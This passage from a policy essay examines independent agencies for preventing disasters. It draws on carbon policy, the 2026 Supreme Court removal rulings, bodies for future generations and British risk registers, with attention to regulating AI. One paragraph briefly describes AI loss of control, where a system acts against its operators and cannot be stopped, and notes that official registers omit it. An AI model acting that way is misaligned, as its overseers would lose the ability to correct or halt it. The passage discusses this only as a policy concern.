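Climate policy came closer than taxation to copying the central bank. *Credible carbon policy* (Helm, Hepburn and Mash, 2003) proposed an independent agency for energy and carbon. *Time inconsistent environmental policy and optimal delegation* (Mash, Helm and Hepburn, 2003) explains the temptation that the agency would remove. A government announces a high carbon tax so that companies will invest in cleaner technology. Once they have invested, it can cut the tax to lower energy prices and win votes. Companies foresee this and do not invest.

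Brunner, Flachsland and Marschinski (2012), in *Credible commitment in carbon policy*, considered an independent agency alongside long-term legislation and a scheme to turn investors' stakes in emission markets into securities. They described all three as palliatives. They also warned that commitment makes it harder for a government to respond to new information.

Power stations and factories in the European Union must hold permits for the carbon dioxide they emit. The price of a permit fell from €30 in January 2008 to less than €5 in January 2013, and the German Council of Economic Experts suggested a central bank for permits to stabilise it. Grosjean, Acworth and colleagues (2014) note in *After Monetary Policy, Climate Policy* that doubts about future policy were only one possible cause of the fall. Europe was also in recession, steel production had fallen by 28% in a single year, and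 companies had bought large numbers of cheap foreign credits.

Grosjean and colleagues asked 23 experts whether the low price of carbon permits was a problem. Their answers split almost evenly between yes, no and "cannot say". The experts also disagreed about the market's main purpose. Some wanted only to meet the emissions limit as cheaply as possible, so they could welcome a low price. Others wanted a high price to encourage new technology. A central bank for carbon could have adjusted the supply of permits, its only instrument, but it would have had no agreed target.

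Ottmar Edenhofer, who directed the climate research institute that published the study, told Stiftung Mercator, the foundation that co-founded the institute, that an independent body with discretion would also require a change to the EU treaties. In January 2014 the European Commission backed a Market Stability Reserve, which adjusts the supply of permits by a fixed rule. The reserve dealt with part of the problem without giving power to new officials.

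Britain created an independent body, the Committee on Climate Change, in 2008. McGregor, Swales and Winning, in *The Committee on Climate Change*, call it the "inverse" of the Bank of England's Monetary Policy Committee. The Monetary Policy Committee receives its goal from the government and controls the interest rate, whereas the climate committee advises on the goal and monitors progress but controls no policy instrument. McGregor and colleagues thought full delegation politically unlikely because serious cuts in emissions might need large rises in fuel prices, and ministers would not want to lose control of such an unpopular decision, even if they would be glad for someone else to take the blame.

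They also observe that carbon policy affects too many sectors for a single regulator like those that oversee gas and electricity. In this respect, frontier AI is closer to monetary policy than carbon is, since only a few companies train the most capable models.

### Whether voters are the problem with AI

American opinion on AI in 2026 fits poorly with one argument for delegation, that voters do not reward protection. Wiblin cites polling in which four in five Americans, including almost 80% of Republicans, want the government to keep AI safety rules even if the rules slow development. He also reports that 67% think AI is advancing too quickly and 2% too slowly.

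The November midterm elections pointed the same way. Lau and colleagues report that Democrats won at least 259 of the 435 seats in the House and 56 of the 100 in the Senate. In an NBC exit poll, more than half of voters said AI and data centres weighed heavily on their choice of candidate, though that answer could reflect worries about electricity bills or land use as much as catastrophe. Wiblin, who had good reason to emphasise the issue, thought AI was only the fourth or fifth most important cause of the swing against the Republicans.

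President Trump opposes binding rules on AI. A bill needs 60 votes to overcome a Senate filibuster, including at least four Republicans, and Wiblin thinks an AI bill could probably get them. Overriding a veto takes 67 votes in the Senate and 290 in the House, including at least 11 Republican senators and about 31 Republican representatives. Wiblin expects that to be very hard for any strong bill.

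If voters want more caution than the people in office, insulating an agency from politics could keep less cautious officials in place. Suppose Congress had created an AI agency in 2026 and the president had filled it with people who shared his view, giving them seven-year terms. They would stay until 2033, past two presidential elections. In Maskin and Tirole's model, too, an official who can't be voted out does worse than a referendum when the chance that the public is right is higher than the chance that the official shares its interests.

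Polls may exaggerate how much caution voters would accept. People who support climate policy often object to higher fuel prices, and few Americans have had to give up anything for AI safety so far. If a strict rule delayed a medical product or eliminated jobs in a swing state, the majority favoring caution might shrink. Politicians could then be right to expect little reward for prevention, despite today's polls.

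The stronger argument for delegation in this case is that concern may fade, as it did in New Orleans after Hurricane Katrina. Wiblin expects another shocking AI incident to make politicians 10 or even 100 times more willing to act. An agency created at such a moment could keep enforcing the rules after the public lost interest. That would protect what voters had wanted from their own later inattention and from the industry, which would still be interested.

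But a crisis is a bad time to write rules that are hard to change. Wiblin predicts that the typical legislator involved will know less about AI than those working on it now, and that an angry public may want to punish AI companies for its own sake. He recommends drafting good legislation beforehand. A legislature could also let the agency revise the technical rules while making it hard to abolish the agency or change its budget or basic goal.

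### What an agency can do about rival countries

Pressure to relax safety rules may come from other countries as well as from voters. McGregor and colleagues describe this problem for greenhouse gases, where each country gains if the others cut their emissions while it does not, so each has a reason to do little. An independent agency in one country leaves that incentive in place.

Suppose two countries are developing a dangerous technology and each adds a 1 in 1,000 yearly risk of a worldwide catastrophe. If one creates a strict agency and cuts its own contribution to 1 in 10,000, the total falls from about 0.20% a year to 0.11%. A 90% reduction at home therefore removes only 45% of the total risk, and less if the other country speeds up to take advantage. The government that created the agency will also face growing demands to override it. Similarly, Grosjean and colleagues argue that the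 long-term credibility of the European permit market would still depend on international climate negotiations even if an independent body ran it.

An agency might still make international promises more believable. Maskin and Tirole suggest that elected officials may struggle to convince foreign governments, for example in arms talks, because they also have to please voters at home. They propose this as a topic for future research and do not model it. A rival that doubts whether a president will keep a promise after the next election might trust the promise more if changing the policy required a new law. The rival would also want a way to check that the agency enforced the rules.

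A country that binds itself before negotiations gives up the threat to speed up AI development, which may be one of its better bargaining tools. The legislature could keep that threat by writing some limits in the agency's mandate to apply only while rival countries observe equivalent ones. The agency would then need reliable information about what those countries were doing, which is harder to get for AI than for emissions or missiles.

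## What makes an agency independent, and how independence is removed

A legislature that wants officials to resist pressure from politicians has to decide which kinds to block. Politicians can appoint friendly officials, wait for unfriendly ones to leave, dismiss them, cut their budgets, give them conflicting goals, suppress their findings or overturn their decisions. A separate protection guards against each of these, and an agency can have some protections without the others.

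### The parts of insulation

Appointment rules make it harder for a president to fill an agency with loyalists. At the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), which enforces American competition and consumer law, at most three of the five commissioners may belong to one party, and the Senate must confirm each one. Such rules don't guarantee expertise. Justice Neil Gorsuch's opinion in the Supreme Court case *Trump v. Slaughter* (2026) describes how William Humphrey, a former congressman who had failed to win a Senate seat, joined the FTC in 1925. His main qualification seems to have been loyalty to the Republican party, perhaps along with connections to lumber companies that an FTC investigation had hurt.

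Long terms that end in different years stop a new president from replacing everyone at once. Federal Reserve governors serve for fourteen years and FTC commissioners for seven. If nobody leaves early, a president fills 29% of the seats at the Federal Reserve and 57% at the FTC in four years (four divided by the length of the term). A president can therefore appoint a majority of the FTC in one term without dismissing anyone. Terms would have to last longer than eight years to prevent that.

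For-cause removal protection stops a president from dismissing agency leaders before their terms end except for specified reasons, which in American statutes are usually inefficiency, neglect of duty or malfeasance in office. The protection matters even for officials nobody tries to dismiss. According to the Supreme Court's *Trump v. Cook* (2026), a Federal Reserve governor who knew that any past misstep could serve as a pretext for removal would keep that in mind when voting.

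Congress normally sets agencies' budgets every year, so it can cripple an agency by cutting its funding, without repealing any law. The Federal Reserve avoids this because it pays its costs from its own income. The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau, which regulates lenders, draws its money from the Federal Reserve, but this did not protect it from the president, who has been able to dismiss its director at will since a 2020 Supreme Court ruling. In February 2025 the acting director, Russell Vought, told the Federal Reserve that the bureau would not take its next instalment. Later that year Congress nearly halved the amount the bureau could request, in a budget law that needed only a simple majority in the Senate. Fees from the regulated industry would also avoid the yearly budget, but they increase the danger that the industry captures the agency.

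A narrow mandate gives officials a reason to refuse when politicians ask them to pursue some other goal. It also limits how far new appointees can change an agency's course. The FTC's mandate to police "unfair or deceptive" practices is broad enough for each administration to pursue its own priorities. Justice Sonia Sotomayor pointed out in *Slaughter* that the FTC's priorities shifted between the Bush, Obama, Trump and Biden administrations, although its commissioners had removal protection throughout.

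If an agency can publish without clearance, ministers cannot suppress its bad news. An American statute bars the White House from requiring advance approval of testimony that the Federal Reserve and several other financial regulators give to Congress. For an agency that works to prevent rare disasters, the power to publish may matter as much as long terms of office, since voters seldom notice disasters that were prevented.

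The last part limits who can cancel an agency's decisions. The British Treasury can give the Bank of England orders on interest rates in extreme economic circumstances, but an order lapses after 28 days unless both Houses of Parliament approve it. In the United States, the Congressional Review Act lets Congress cancel a new regulation without facing a filibuster, though only for a limited time and subject to the president's veto. The White House can also intervene before a regulation is final, by reviewing important drafts. Previous presidents applied this review mainly to ordinary departments, but in 2025 President Trump extended it to many independent agencies.

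### Measuring independence

In *Policy Credibility and Delegation to Independent Regulatory Agencies* (2002), Fabrizio Gilardi adapted economists' indices of central bank independence to regulatory agencies. He scored each agency on questions about its head, its board, its relations with government and parliament, its control of money and staff, and its regulatory powers. Each answer scores between 0 and 1. For example, a term of more than eight years scores 1, and no fixed term scores 0. Gilardi averaged the scores within each of the five groups and then averaged the groups.

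The Consumer Financial Protection Bureau's experience suggests that when one part of an agency's independence is missing, another can become useless. Averaging the parts into a single score instead assumes that strength in one can make up for weakness in another. Dismissal is the subject of one of six questions in each of two groups, so ending removal protection would lower an agency's score by at most about 0.07, though the practical loss of independence could be much larger.

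Jennifer Selin's *What Makes an Agency Independent?* (2015) measures the independence of 321 American federal agencies using 50 structural features. It uses a statistical model to find which features tend to occur together, instead of giving each feature a fixed weight. It finds two dimensions of independence, limits on who may hold the top posts and limits on politicians' power to review the agency's policies. An agency can rank high on one and low on the other, which the usual division into independent commissions and ordinary departments hides.

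These scores measure formal independence, meaning independence in law. Actual independence is harder to observe. In *Shall the Law Set Them Free?* (2013), Chris Hanretty and Christel Koop inferred it from the turnover of agency heads, including whether they left after a change of government. They found that agencies with more independence in law also had more in practice, and that respect for the rule of law in the country mattered too. Martino Maggetti compared Western European regulators in 2007 and concluded that formal independence was neither necessary nor sufficient for actual independence. Both findings can be right, because a law may increase actual independence on average without securing it in every agency.

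Politicians also adapt to an agency's independence through their choice of appointees. Laurenz Ennser-Jedenastik (2015) found that Western European governments were more likely to appoint people with ties to a governing party when the agency had more legal independence. Ministers who can't give an official orders have more reason to choose that official carefully. Turnover figures may not show this, because a loyal official has little reason to leave.

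Conversely, custom can protect an agency that has no legal protection. The statutes for the Securities and Exchange Commission, which regulates American financial markets, do not protect its members from removal. Gorsuch notes that presidents and courts still generally treated them as independent until the ruling in *Slaughter*.

### *Trump v. Slaughter*

President Trump nominated Rebecca Slaughter, a Democrat, to the FTC in 2018, and the Senate confirmed her for a second term in 2024. In March 2025, when the FTC had two members from each party and one vacancy, he dismissed her and the other Democrat, Alvaro Bedoya. He did not accuse either of inefficiency, neglect or malfeasance. He told them that their service no longer fit his administration's priorities, and claimed that the Constitution gave him the power to remove them.

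Slaughter sued, and a district court ordered her reinstatement under *Humphrey's Executor v. United States*, a 1935 case about the same William Humphrey. Franklin Roosevelt had dismissed Humphrey to appoint a commissioner more sympathetic to the New Deal. Humphrey died during the litigation, but the Supreme Court ruled unanimously for his estate. It reasoned that the FTC helped Congress and the courts do their work and exercised no executive power, so Congress could limit the president's power to dismiss its commissioners. Congress later created many more agencies on this model.

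On 29 June 2026 the Supreme Court ruled against Slaughter by six votes to three and overruled *Humphrey's Executor*. Chief Justice John Roberts argued that because the Constitution gives "the executive Power" to one president, officials who use that power must answer to the president, and that they do so only if the president can dismiss them at will. The Constitution doesn't mention removal, so Roberts relied on its structure, on debates in the first Congress in 1789 and on *Myers v. United States*, a 1926 ruling about a dismissed postmaster.

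Roberts found that the FTC exercises executive power when it writes binding regulations, decides cases against companies in its own proceedings and sues in federal court. He also rejected the idea that removal protection takes an agency out of politics, arguing that an agency free of the president often becomes more dependent on Congress. This matters for disaster prevention because members of the House face an election every two years and have shorter time horizons than the president.

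Sotomayor, joined by Justices Elena Kagan and Ketanji Brown Jackson, replied that because the Constitution does not mention removal, it leaves the choice to Congress and the president. Congress had been creating independent commissions since 1887. She accepted that accountability to the president is valuable, but also gave weight to stability and impartiality. Presidents could influence the FTC in other ways, including by choosing its chair, and could still dismiss a commissioner who neglected the job.

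Sotomayor also argued that the rules protecting an agency's independence depend on one another. A president who can dismiss commissioners at will can evade a party-balance rule by dismissing everyone from the other party, and can cut any fixed term short. Enough dismissals could leave a five-member commission with only its chair. When the Court ruled, the FTC had only two commissioners, both Republicans.

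ABA Journal's *Supreme Court expands Trump’s power over the federal bureaucracy* estimates that the ruling affects roughly two dozen other agencies. Sotomayor's list includes the Chemical Safety Board and the Nuclear Regulatory Commission. The president had already dismissed a member of the Nuclear Regulatory Commission in 2025. In *Supreme Court Rules “Independent” Executive Agencies Unconstitutional* (2026), the law firm Gibson Dunn expects policy to change more between administrations, which a commitment device should prevent.

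The majority left several matters open:

- **Agencies without executive power.** Roberts did not define executive power fully. Quoting an older case, he noted that "investigative and informative" work may merely assist Congress. A body that only studies accidents and publishes reports might therefore keep its protection, although Sotomayor expected the Chemical Safety Board, which investigates disasters, to lose it.
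- **Lower-ranking officials.** In Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Slaughter and the Future of For-Cause Removal Protections* (2026), lawyers who advise Congress ask whether the president may now directly dismiss officials whom agency heads appoint. They see possible consequences for administrative judges and civil servants too.
- **Specialised courts.** The Court did not decide whether Congress may protect the judges of bodies such as the Tax Court.
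- **Existing powers and decisions.** The law firm Paul Weiss expects companies to challenge past penalties and regulations. They may also argue that an agency should lose some of its powers if Congress granted them only because the agency was independent.

Gorsuch agreed with the result but worried that Congress may have given agencies broad powers on the assumption that presidents would not control them. Those powers remain, and the president now controls them. Congress delegated them by simple majority, but a president who wants to keep them can veto any law that takes them back.

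### The exception for the Federal Reserve

On the same day, the Court ruled five to four that Lisa Cook, a Federal Reserve governor whose term runs until 2038, could stay in office while she challenged her dismissal, leaving a district court's order in place. In August 2025 the head of another federal agency accused her of committing mortgage fraud before she took office, which she denies. President Trump then announced her dismissal, the first of a governor in the central bank's 111-year history.

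Roberts, writing again for the majority, held that Cook should have received an explanation of the evidence, a way to respond and a deadline for doing so. A social media post demanding her resignation did not meet these requirements. He also held that courts can review whether the president has sufficient cause, which depends on how serious the alleged misconduct is and how closely it relates to a governor's duties. A president may not use an accusation just to replace a governor with someone more agreeable.

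The majority used history to distinguish the Federal Reserve from the FTC. Congress chartered the First Bank of the United States in 1791 under directors who answered to private shareholders. In the Second Bank, chartered in 1816, the president appointed five of the twenty-five directors. Roberts saw the Federal Reserve as continuing this tradition of keeping politicians from interfering with monetary policy. The Federal Reserve is far more powerful than either bank was, but he thought the principle mattered more than an exact match.

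The dissenters in *Slaughter* joined this ruling but found the distinction hard to justify. Sotomayor asked why only agencies that influence monetary policy should be exempt from the general rule, and how closely the Federal Reserve must resemble its predecessors to keep its exemption. Justice Clarence Thomas would have ended the protection, and Justice Amy Coney Barrett saw "serious tension" between the two decisions. The historical argument does not depend on whether interest rates need more insulation than nuclear safety. If it did, the evidence about short horizons and delayed harms would apply to both.

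The Congressional Research Service's *Trump v. Cook and For-Cause Removal of Federal Reserve Governors* (2026) suggests that courts may now look for founding-era equivalents when they judge other agencies. Such an equivalent would be hard to find for a regulator of a new technology. Putting the regulator inside the Federal Reserve would probably not work, since Roberts wrote in a footnote that the ruling does not let Congress give the central bank extra regulatory powers only distantly related to monetary policy.

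Cook could still lose her seat. The law firm DLA Piper explains in *Supreme Court overrules Humphrey’s Executor, upholds Federal Reserve independence* (2026) that the president may try again to remove her after giving her a proper opportunity to respond. The lower courts must still decide whether the mortgage allegations, if true, would justify removing her.

### What Congress can still do

The Congressional Research Service lists ways in which Congress could still limit a president's control over a commission. The Senate can refuse to confirm nominees, and Congress could require confirmation for lower-ranking officials too. Congress could also prescribe procedures for an agency to follow before acting, set a quorum (a minimum number of members who must take part in a decision) or require more than a bare majority of votes. It could take back an agency's powers, divide them among other agencies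 or abolish the agency, though Gorsuch's point about vetoes applies here.

These options mostly prevent an agency from acting. Suppose a five-member commission needs four votes to change a rule, and three members belong to the president's party. They need at least one vote from the other party. If the president dismisses both opponents, the remaining three cannot reach four votes, so the existing rule stands. If the threshold were 80% of sitting members, those three could still change the rule by voting together, so Congress would have to write the threshold as a fixed number.

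A quorum requirement would suit a president who wanted no new safety rules, because dismissing members can leave an agency unable to act. After President Trump dismissed Gwynne Wilcox from the National Labor Relations Board in January 2025, the board had two members and needed three to decide cases. It had no quorum for most of that year. The Congressional Research Service warns that quorum requirements may leave an agency unable to act quickly "or at all."

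The effect of paralysis depends on what the law allows while the agency does nothing. An agency without a quorum cannot let a chemical plant open if the law requires a permit, but it also cannot stop the plant if the law lets it open unless the agency objects. Quorum and voting rules therefore protect the public better when companies need permits. But permits make delay expensive for companies, which would then press Congress to change the law.

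Congress could also place an independent agency within the legislative branch. Roberts wrote that Congress may create such agencies to help with its own work. The head of the Government Accountability Office, which audits federal programmes for Congress, serves a fifteen-year term, and the president cannot dismiss them. Congress could have a similar body monitor severe risks, but could not give it the power to punish companies.

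### The cost of reversal

An agency can lose its independence if the president can dismiss its leaders. Politicians can also end that independence by rewriting the law that grants it, which is much harder in some political systems than in others.

| Arrangement | What it takes to undo it |
|---|---|
| European Central Bank, protected by treaty | Agreement and ratification by all 27 EU countries |
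| Federal Reserve, protected by an American statute | House majority, usually 60 Senate votes, and the president's signature or an override of a veto |
| Bank of England, protected by a British statute | A majority in the House of Commons, which the House of Lords can delay but not stop |
| Body created by executive order | The president's signature |

The European treaties also protect the heads of national central banks. Latvia's authorities suspended the governor of its central bank, Ilmārs Rimšēvičs, during a corruption investigation in 2018. The EU's Court of Justice annulled the suspension the following year because Latvia had not supplied enough evidence of misconduct. A national government cannot remove this protection by amending its own law. The disadvantage is that one country can block a sensible reform of the treaties.

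A British government with a secure majority could end the Bank of England's independence within about a year. Rogoff's argument that a slow repeal protects a central bank applies to the Bank, but the delay would do less for a disaster agency because it would protect it for only another year.

An executive order gives the weakest protection. President Biden issued one on AI safety in October 2023, and President Trump revoked it on his first day in office in January 2025. The US government's AI testing centre also began without its own statute.

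An expiry date can remove an agency's legal protection, because its supporters must then pass a new law to keep it. Congress chartered the First and Second Banks for twenty years each, and let the First Bank's charter lapse in 1811. In 1832 Congress voted to extend the Second Bank's charter, but Andrew Jackson, who objected to a bank he couldn't control, vetoed the bill. If the charter had been permanent, Jackson's opponents could have protected the bank by blocking a repeal. After the charter expired, the United States had no central bank for almost eighty years. Legislators often accept an expiry date as a compromise, but it may seriously weaken an agency meant to outlast changes of government.

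### Three bodies for future generations

In 2001 Israel's parliament, the Knesset, established a Commission for Future Generations to represent people who cannot yet vote, and chose Shlomo Shoham, a former judge, to lead it. He could demand information from public bodies and could delay a bill by asking for time to prepare an opinion on it. Members of the Knesset came to resent the commission's cost and its interference in their work. They appointed no successor when Shoham's five-year term ended in 2006, and in 2010 they repealed the law that established the commission. The fixed term had protected Shoham from dismissal, but nothing protected the commission if the Knesset left his post vacant.

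In 2008, Hungary's parliament elected Sándor Fülöp to a six-year term as its first ombudsman for future generations. He investigated complaints about the environment and could ask authorities to halt harmful projects. In 2010 the Fidesz party won more than two-thirds of the seats, enough to replace the constitution. The new constitution took effect in January 2012 and merged Hungary's separate ombudsmen into one office. Fülöp's post became a deputy position with weaker powers, two years before his term was due to end.

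The same reform removed Hungary's data protection commissioner, whose independence EU law required. In 2014 the Court of Justice ruled that Hungary had broken EU law by ending his term early, but by then a new authority had been doing his work for more than two years. No equivalent EU rule covered the ombudsman for future generations. An outside court can therefore discourage a government from dismissing an official, although its ruling may come too late to save the office.

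Wales still has its commissioner. A 2015 law requires Welsh public bodies to consider the long-term effects of their decisions, and the commissioner advises them and reviews their conduct. They must respond publicly to the commissioner's recommendations but can reject them. Sophie Howe held the post from 2016, and Derek Walker succeeded her in 2023 for a seven-year term.

These cases fit the idea that politicians tolerate a body that advises them and abolish one that obstructs them, but three cases cannot establish this. A simpler explanation for the Welsh result is that Labour, which passed the 2015 law, led every Welsh government during the commissioner's first ten years. Hungary's ombudsman faced a government led by a different party after two years.

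A government can close an advisory body by withdrawing its funding, even when nobody objects to the body's powers. Britain's Sustainable Development Commission advised ministers and monitored their environmental performance. The government that took office in 2010 stopped funding the commission, which closed in 2011 without Parliament having to repeal a law.

### How long American agencies last

David Lewis's *The Politics of Agency Termination* (2002) found that 62% of the American agencies created between 1946 and 1997 had ended by 1997, contrary to the common belief that government agencies never die. Changes in political control were an important cause. Some of the agencies' work continued under other names, so the figure overstates how often the government stopped doing something.

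In a 2004 article, Lewis found that agencies insulated from the president lasted longer than others. Insulation may explain only part of the difference, because Congress may insulate the agencies it cares about most, which it would defend anyway.

An agency that guards against rare disasters has to last for decades, so a modest difference in its yearly risk of abolition matters a great deal. An agency with a 3% chance of abolition each year has about a 22% chance of lasting fifty years. Halving the yearly risk raises that to 47%, so an agency guarding against a once-a-century flood would still more likely than not be abolished within the first fifty years.

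The insulated agencies in Lewis's data also operated while *Humphrey's Executor* was good law, and courts would have enforced the removal protection that many of them had. A new American regulator that wrote rules or punished companies would lack that protection, so its chances of lasting may be closer to those of the ordinary agencies in his data.

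## National risk offices and chief risk officers: advice without power

After *Slaughter*, the president can dismiss the leaders of an American regulator that punishes companies, but the leaders of a body that only investigates and reports may still be protected from dismissal. Advisory bodies are also easier to create, because ministers give up very little power to them. A national risk office is a government unit that identifies and ranks severe risks and reports on preparedness. A chief risk officer is a senior official who assesses an organisation's risks independently of the people who run its operations. Neither can order anyone to build a dike, so when politicians would rather wait, they can only persuade them or make it embarrassing to refuse.

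### How advice can commit a government

In the strongest version of the arrangement, the adviser publishes a recommendation and the law requires the government to respond by a set date. A government that rejects the recommendation must give its reasons in public, and journalists, opposition parties and sometimes courts can use those reasons against it.

In the earlier example of a programme that every government postpones, advice alone would work only if the embarrassment of refusing it outweighed the government's gain from refusing. That gain is 0.14 if the programme is dropped, and 0.49 if a successor would start it next year.

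Advisers find "yes, but later" the hardest answer to deal with, because a minister who promises to consider a recommendation suffers almost no political damage that year, while one who rejects it outright gives the opposition something to attack. An adviser who repeats the recommendation every year, and records what the government has done about it, makes each further delay a little more damaging.

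The consequences of ignoring an adviser also depend on who else pays attention to its advice. Britain's Office for Budget Responsibility publishes economic forecasts and has no power over taxes. In September 2022 Liz Truss's government announced large tax cuts without a forecast from the office. The pound fell to a record low against the dollar within days, the Bank of England stepped in to buy government bonds, and Truss announced her resignation the following month. The unfunded tax cuts probably caused most of the damage, but the missing forecast made investors more nervous. A minister who ignores a warning about a pandemic faces less immediate pressure, because few people lose money that day.

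### From a scenario to a score and an owner

A list of risks helps people ask what a government is doing about them. Britain has published one since 2008, according to BBC News' *Future pandemic and extreme weather among key threats to UK*. The latest edition, the UK government's *National Risk Register 2026* (2026), appeared in July and is the public version of a classified assessment.

Each risk belongs to a lead department, which handles the subject day to day. Its officials write a "reasonable worst-case scenario", which the UK government's *A Guide to the 2026 National Risk Register* (2026) defines as the worst plausible version of a risk after excluding highly unlikely extremes. They estimate how likely the scenario is over five years for accidents and natural hazards, and over two years for deliberate attacks. They also score its impact from 1 to 5 on seven dimensions, including human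 welfare, the economy and the environment, and the most severe consequences count most toward the overall score. Panels of outside experts with independent chairs review the results.

The scenario for a pandemic caused by an unknown pathogen assumes that half the population falls ill. Officials rate its impact at 5 and its likelihood at 5–25% over five years, or roughly 1–6% a year. The lead department must then make sure that plans exist. In a separate internal exercise, officials assess 23 emergency response capabilities to judge whether the country could cope with the worst-case scenarios.

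The Netherlands uses similar steps but divides the work differently. A network of analysts writes the assessment, drawing on the national public health institute, the research organisation TNO, the Clingendael think tank and the intelligence services. Ministers then respond with a security strategy. As a result, the people who score a risk less often work for a department that a high score would make look bad. The two countries also use different likelihood bands. The Dutch bands below come from the interior ministry's 2009 guide, *Working with Scenarios, Risk Assessment and Capabilities*.

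| Band | UK: chance in five years | Upper limit per year | Netherlands: chance in five years | Upper limit per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | below 0.2% | 1 in 2,500 | below 0.05% | 1 in 10,000 |
| 2 | 0.2–1% | 1 in 500 | 0.05–0.5% | 1 in 1,000 |
| 3 | 1–5% | 1 in 100 | 0.5–5% | 1 in 100 |
| 4 | 5–25% | 1 in 18 | 5–50% | 1 in 8 |
| 5 | above 25% | none | above 50% | none |

Neither scale gives much information about very rare events. A British regulator that cut the yearly risk of a catastrophe from 1 in 3,000 to 1 in a million would leave it in the same likelihood band. The impact scale has a similar problem at the top, because the 2023 register gave its highest fatality score to any event with more than 1,000 deaths. An accident that would kill 2,000 people and a disaster that would kill 30 million could therefore fall in the same square on the chart. If each had a 0.15% chance of happening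 in five years, the first would cause an average of 3 deaths and the second 45,000.

Assessing the wrong scenario does more damage than using a coarse scale. In a Lords debate republished by the website Parallel Parliament (2023), the opening speaker recalled that officials had described the British risk assessment as a gold standard. The assessment had ranked a pandemic among the gravest risks, but it assumed that the cause would be influenza and estimated that a new coronavirus would cause up to 100 deaths. By the time of the debate, about 211,000 people had died. According to the Cabinet Office's *The UK Government Resilience Action Plan 2026 Implementation Report* (2026), planners now consider all five routes by which a disease can spread. The Cabinet Office is also reviewing the method to allow several scenarios for each risk, with changes due from 2027.

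UK officials class AI, unlike floods and pandemics, as a chronic risk, meaning a long-term pressure that gradually wears down the economy, security or way of life. Climate change and antimicrobial resistance are in the same category. The UK government's *Chronic Risks Analysis*, published in July 2025, covers 26 such risks and gives them no likelihood scores, on the grounds that probabilities are less useful for systemic, long-lasting problems.

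That description fits job losses or a steady rise in fraud. But a loss of control, in which an AI system acts against its operators' wishes and they cannot stop it, could happen in a day. In February 2026 an MP asked whether the next register would include such scenarios. The reply, recorded in Parallel Parliament's *Artificial Intelligence* (2026), was that the technology department includes them in its own AI risk register. The guide to the register's July edition still lists AI as a chronic risk, and none of the new entries it describes is a loss-of-control scenario.

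Officials score chemical and nuclear terrorism by judgement, with few past cases to go on. They could score loss of control of AI the same way, though they could reasonably object that it has no past cases at all from which to estimate a probability. Leaving it out of the main register matters mainly because each risk scored there has a public worst-case scenario against which outsiders can compare the government's plans.

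The US Global Catastrophic Risk Management Act of 2022 comes closer to covering extreme risks. It requires the federal government to assess catastrophic and existential risks over the next thirty years, and to repeat the assessment every ten years. The research organisation RAND published the first assessment in 2024, covering AI, pandemics, nuclear war and rapid climate change, as well as asteroid impacts and supervolcanoes, which would look negligible over a five-year horizon. Ten years is a long gap for AI, however, because an assessment from 2024 would still be the current one in 2033.

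### Three British proposals for someone to check the scores

In June 2021 the Centre for Long-Term Resilience, a British think tank, published *Future Proof*, co-written by the philosopher Toby Ord. It recommended that the government copy the "three lines of defence" that banks use. In a bank, traders and lenders are responsible for the risks they take, a separate risk department sets limits for them and checks on them, and auditors check both groups. In government, departments would be responsible for their own risks, a central office under a chief risk officer would oversee them, and an independent institute would scrutinise the whole system.

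Britain already had the first line of defence. The other two were weak because the Cabinet Office both coordinated the risk assessment and helped run the emergency response. No one was responsible for telling ministers that a department had planned for the wrong disease.

A House of Lords committee reached a similar conclusion in December 2021. *Preparing for Extreme Risks* recommended an Office for Preparedness and Resilience, headed by a government chief risk officer. A year later, the government instead announced a head of resilience within the Cabinet Office and promised an annual statement to Parliament on risk and resilience, the first of which came in December 2023.

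The UK Covid-19 Inquiry went further in July 2024. The last of the ten recommendations in its *Module 1 Report* was to create an independent statutory body to assess preparedness across the country, recommend what capabilities the country needed and advise ministers. In her statement on the report, the inquiry's chair, Heather Hallett, called this recommendation the most important. The body would have no power over budgets or departments. Hallett asked ministers to set it up temporarily within twelve months, without waiting for legislation.

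In its January 2025 reply, the UK government agreed that independent advice and assessment were essential, but it did not agree to create the body Hallett had proposed. It said it would spend more time working out the right way to get outside challenge. It also said that ministers would always remain responsible for policy and spending, though Hallett had not asked them to give up decisions about either.

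The government offered eight standing expert groups to review risk scores, and more use of red teams, who attack a plan to find its faults. In a debate on Parallel Parliament (2025), a minister added that the Cabinet Office would take a larger role in catastrophic risks, while departments would keep the lead on smaller emergencies.

*Ministers sidestep 'most important' recommendation from first Covid Inquiry report* (Markson, 2025) described the refusal to civil service readers the next day, but the refusal seems to have done ministers little harm. An inquiry is also poorly placed to press the point, because it reports on a subject once and then moves on. The government tracks its commitments to the inquiry on a public dashboard, which helps people follow what it accepted more than what it avoided.

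The government has done some of what the body would have done. By July 2026 it had red-teamed its own assessment of all 23 emergency capabilities for the first time. It had also committed to independent panels to examine plans for the worst crises, which it piloted in December 2025, but it had not launched the full programme. In autumn 2025 it held the largest pandemic exercise in British history. The inquiry wanted a report within three months of each exercise. The government had said reports might take up to twelve months, and it now expects to publish this one in winter 2026.

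In July 2026 the security minister, Angela Eagle, defended the system before the House of Lords National Resilience Committee (2026), arguing that departments know their own sectors, whereas a separate organisation would have to prepare for everything without specialist knowledge. Roger Hargreaves, the official who runs the system day to day, feared that a separate organisation would lead other officials to see resilience as somebody else's job. Paddy McGuinness, a former deputy national security adviser, said in evidence to UK Parliament that departments hold the statutory powers, so any central body would have to work through them.

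These are good reasons not to take emergency planning away from departments. They have less force against a body that only inspects the plans, because departments would still do the planning. A better objection is that inspectors without specialist knowledge might miss important faults, or that a body judging 95 different risks would judge them superficially. The government has partly answered that objection by recruiting outside specialists for its panels. The panels still differ from an independent inspectorate because ministers decide which plans they examine and can stop convening them.

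In November 2026 the same Lords committee, the National Resilience Committee, said in the summary of *Are we ready?* that the government appeared complacent and that most plans assumed one emergency at a time. The committee wants a Cabinet minister for resilience with no other duties, supported by a chief resilience officer at permanent secretary level, the highest rank in a department (UK Parliament, *Government must act urgently to prepare UK for growing risks*, 2026). The prime minister would make the annual statement to Parliament (Raj, *UK underprepared for major crises, needs to overhaul approach, warns report*, 2026). The Cabinet Office told IBTimes UK that it would review the recommendations (*House of Lords Warns UK Is Underprepared for Cyber Attacks*).

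The committee's chief resilience officer would outrank the present officials but be less independent than Hallett's body, because the officer would work for the minister whose plans needed checking. Whether rank or independence matters more is partly an empirical question, and most of the relevant evidence comes from banks.

### What happened to banks with strong risk officers

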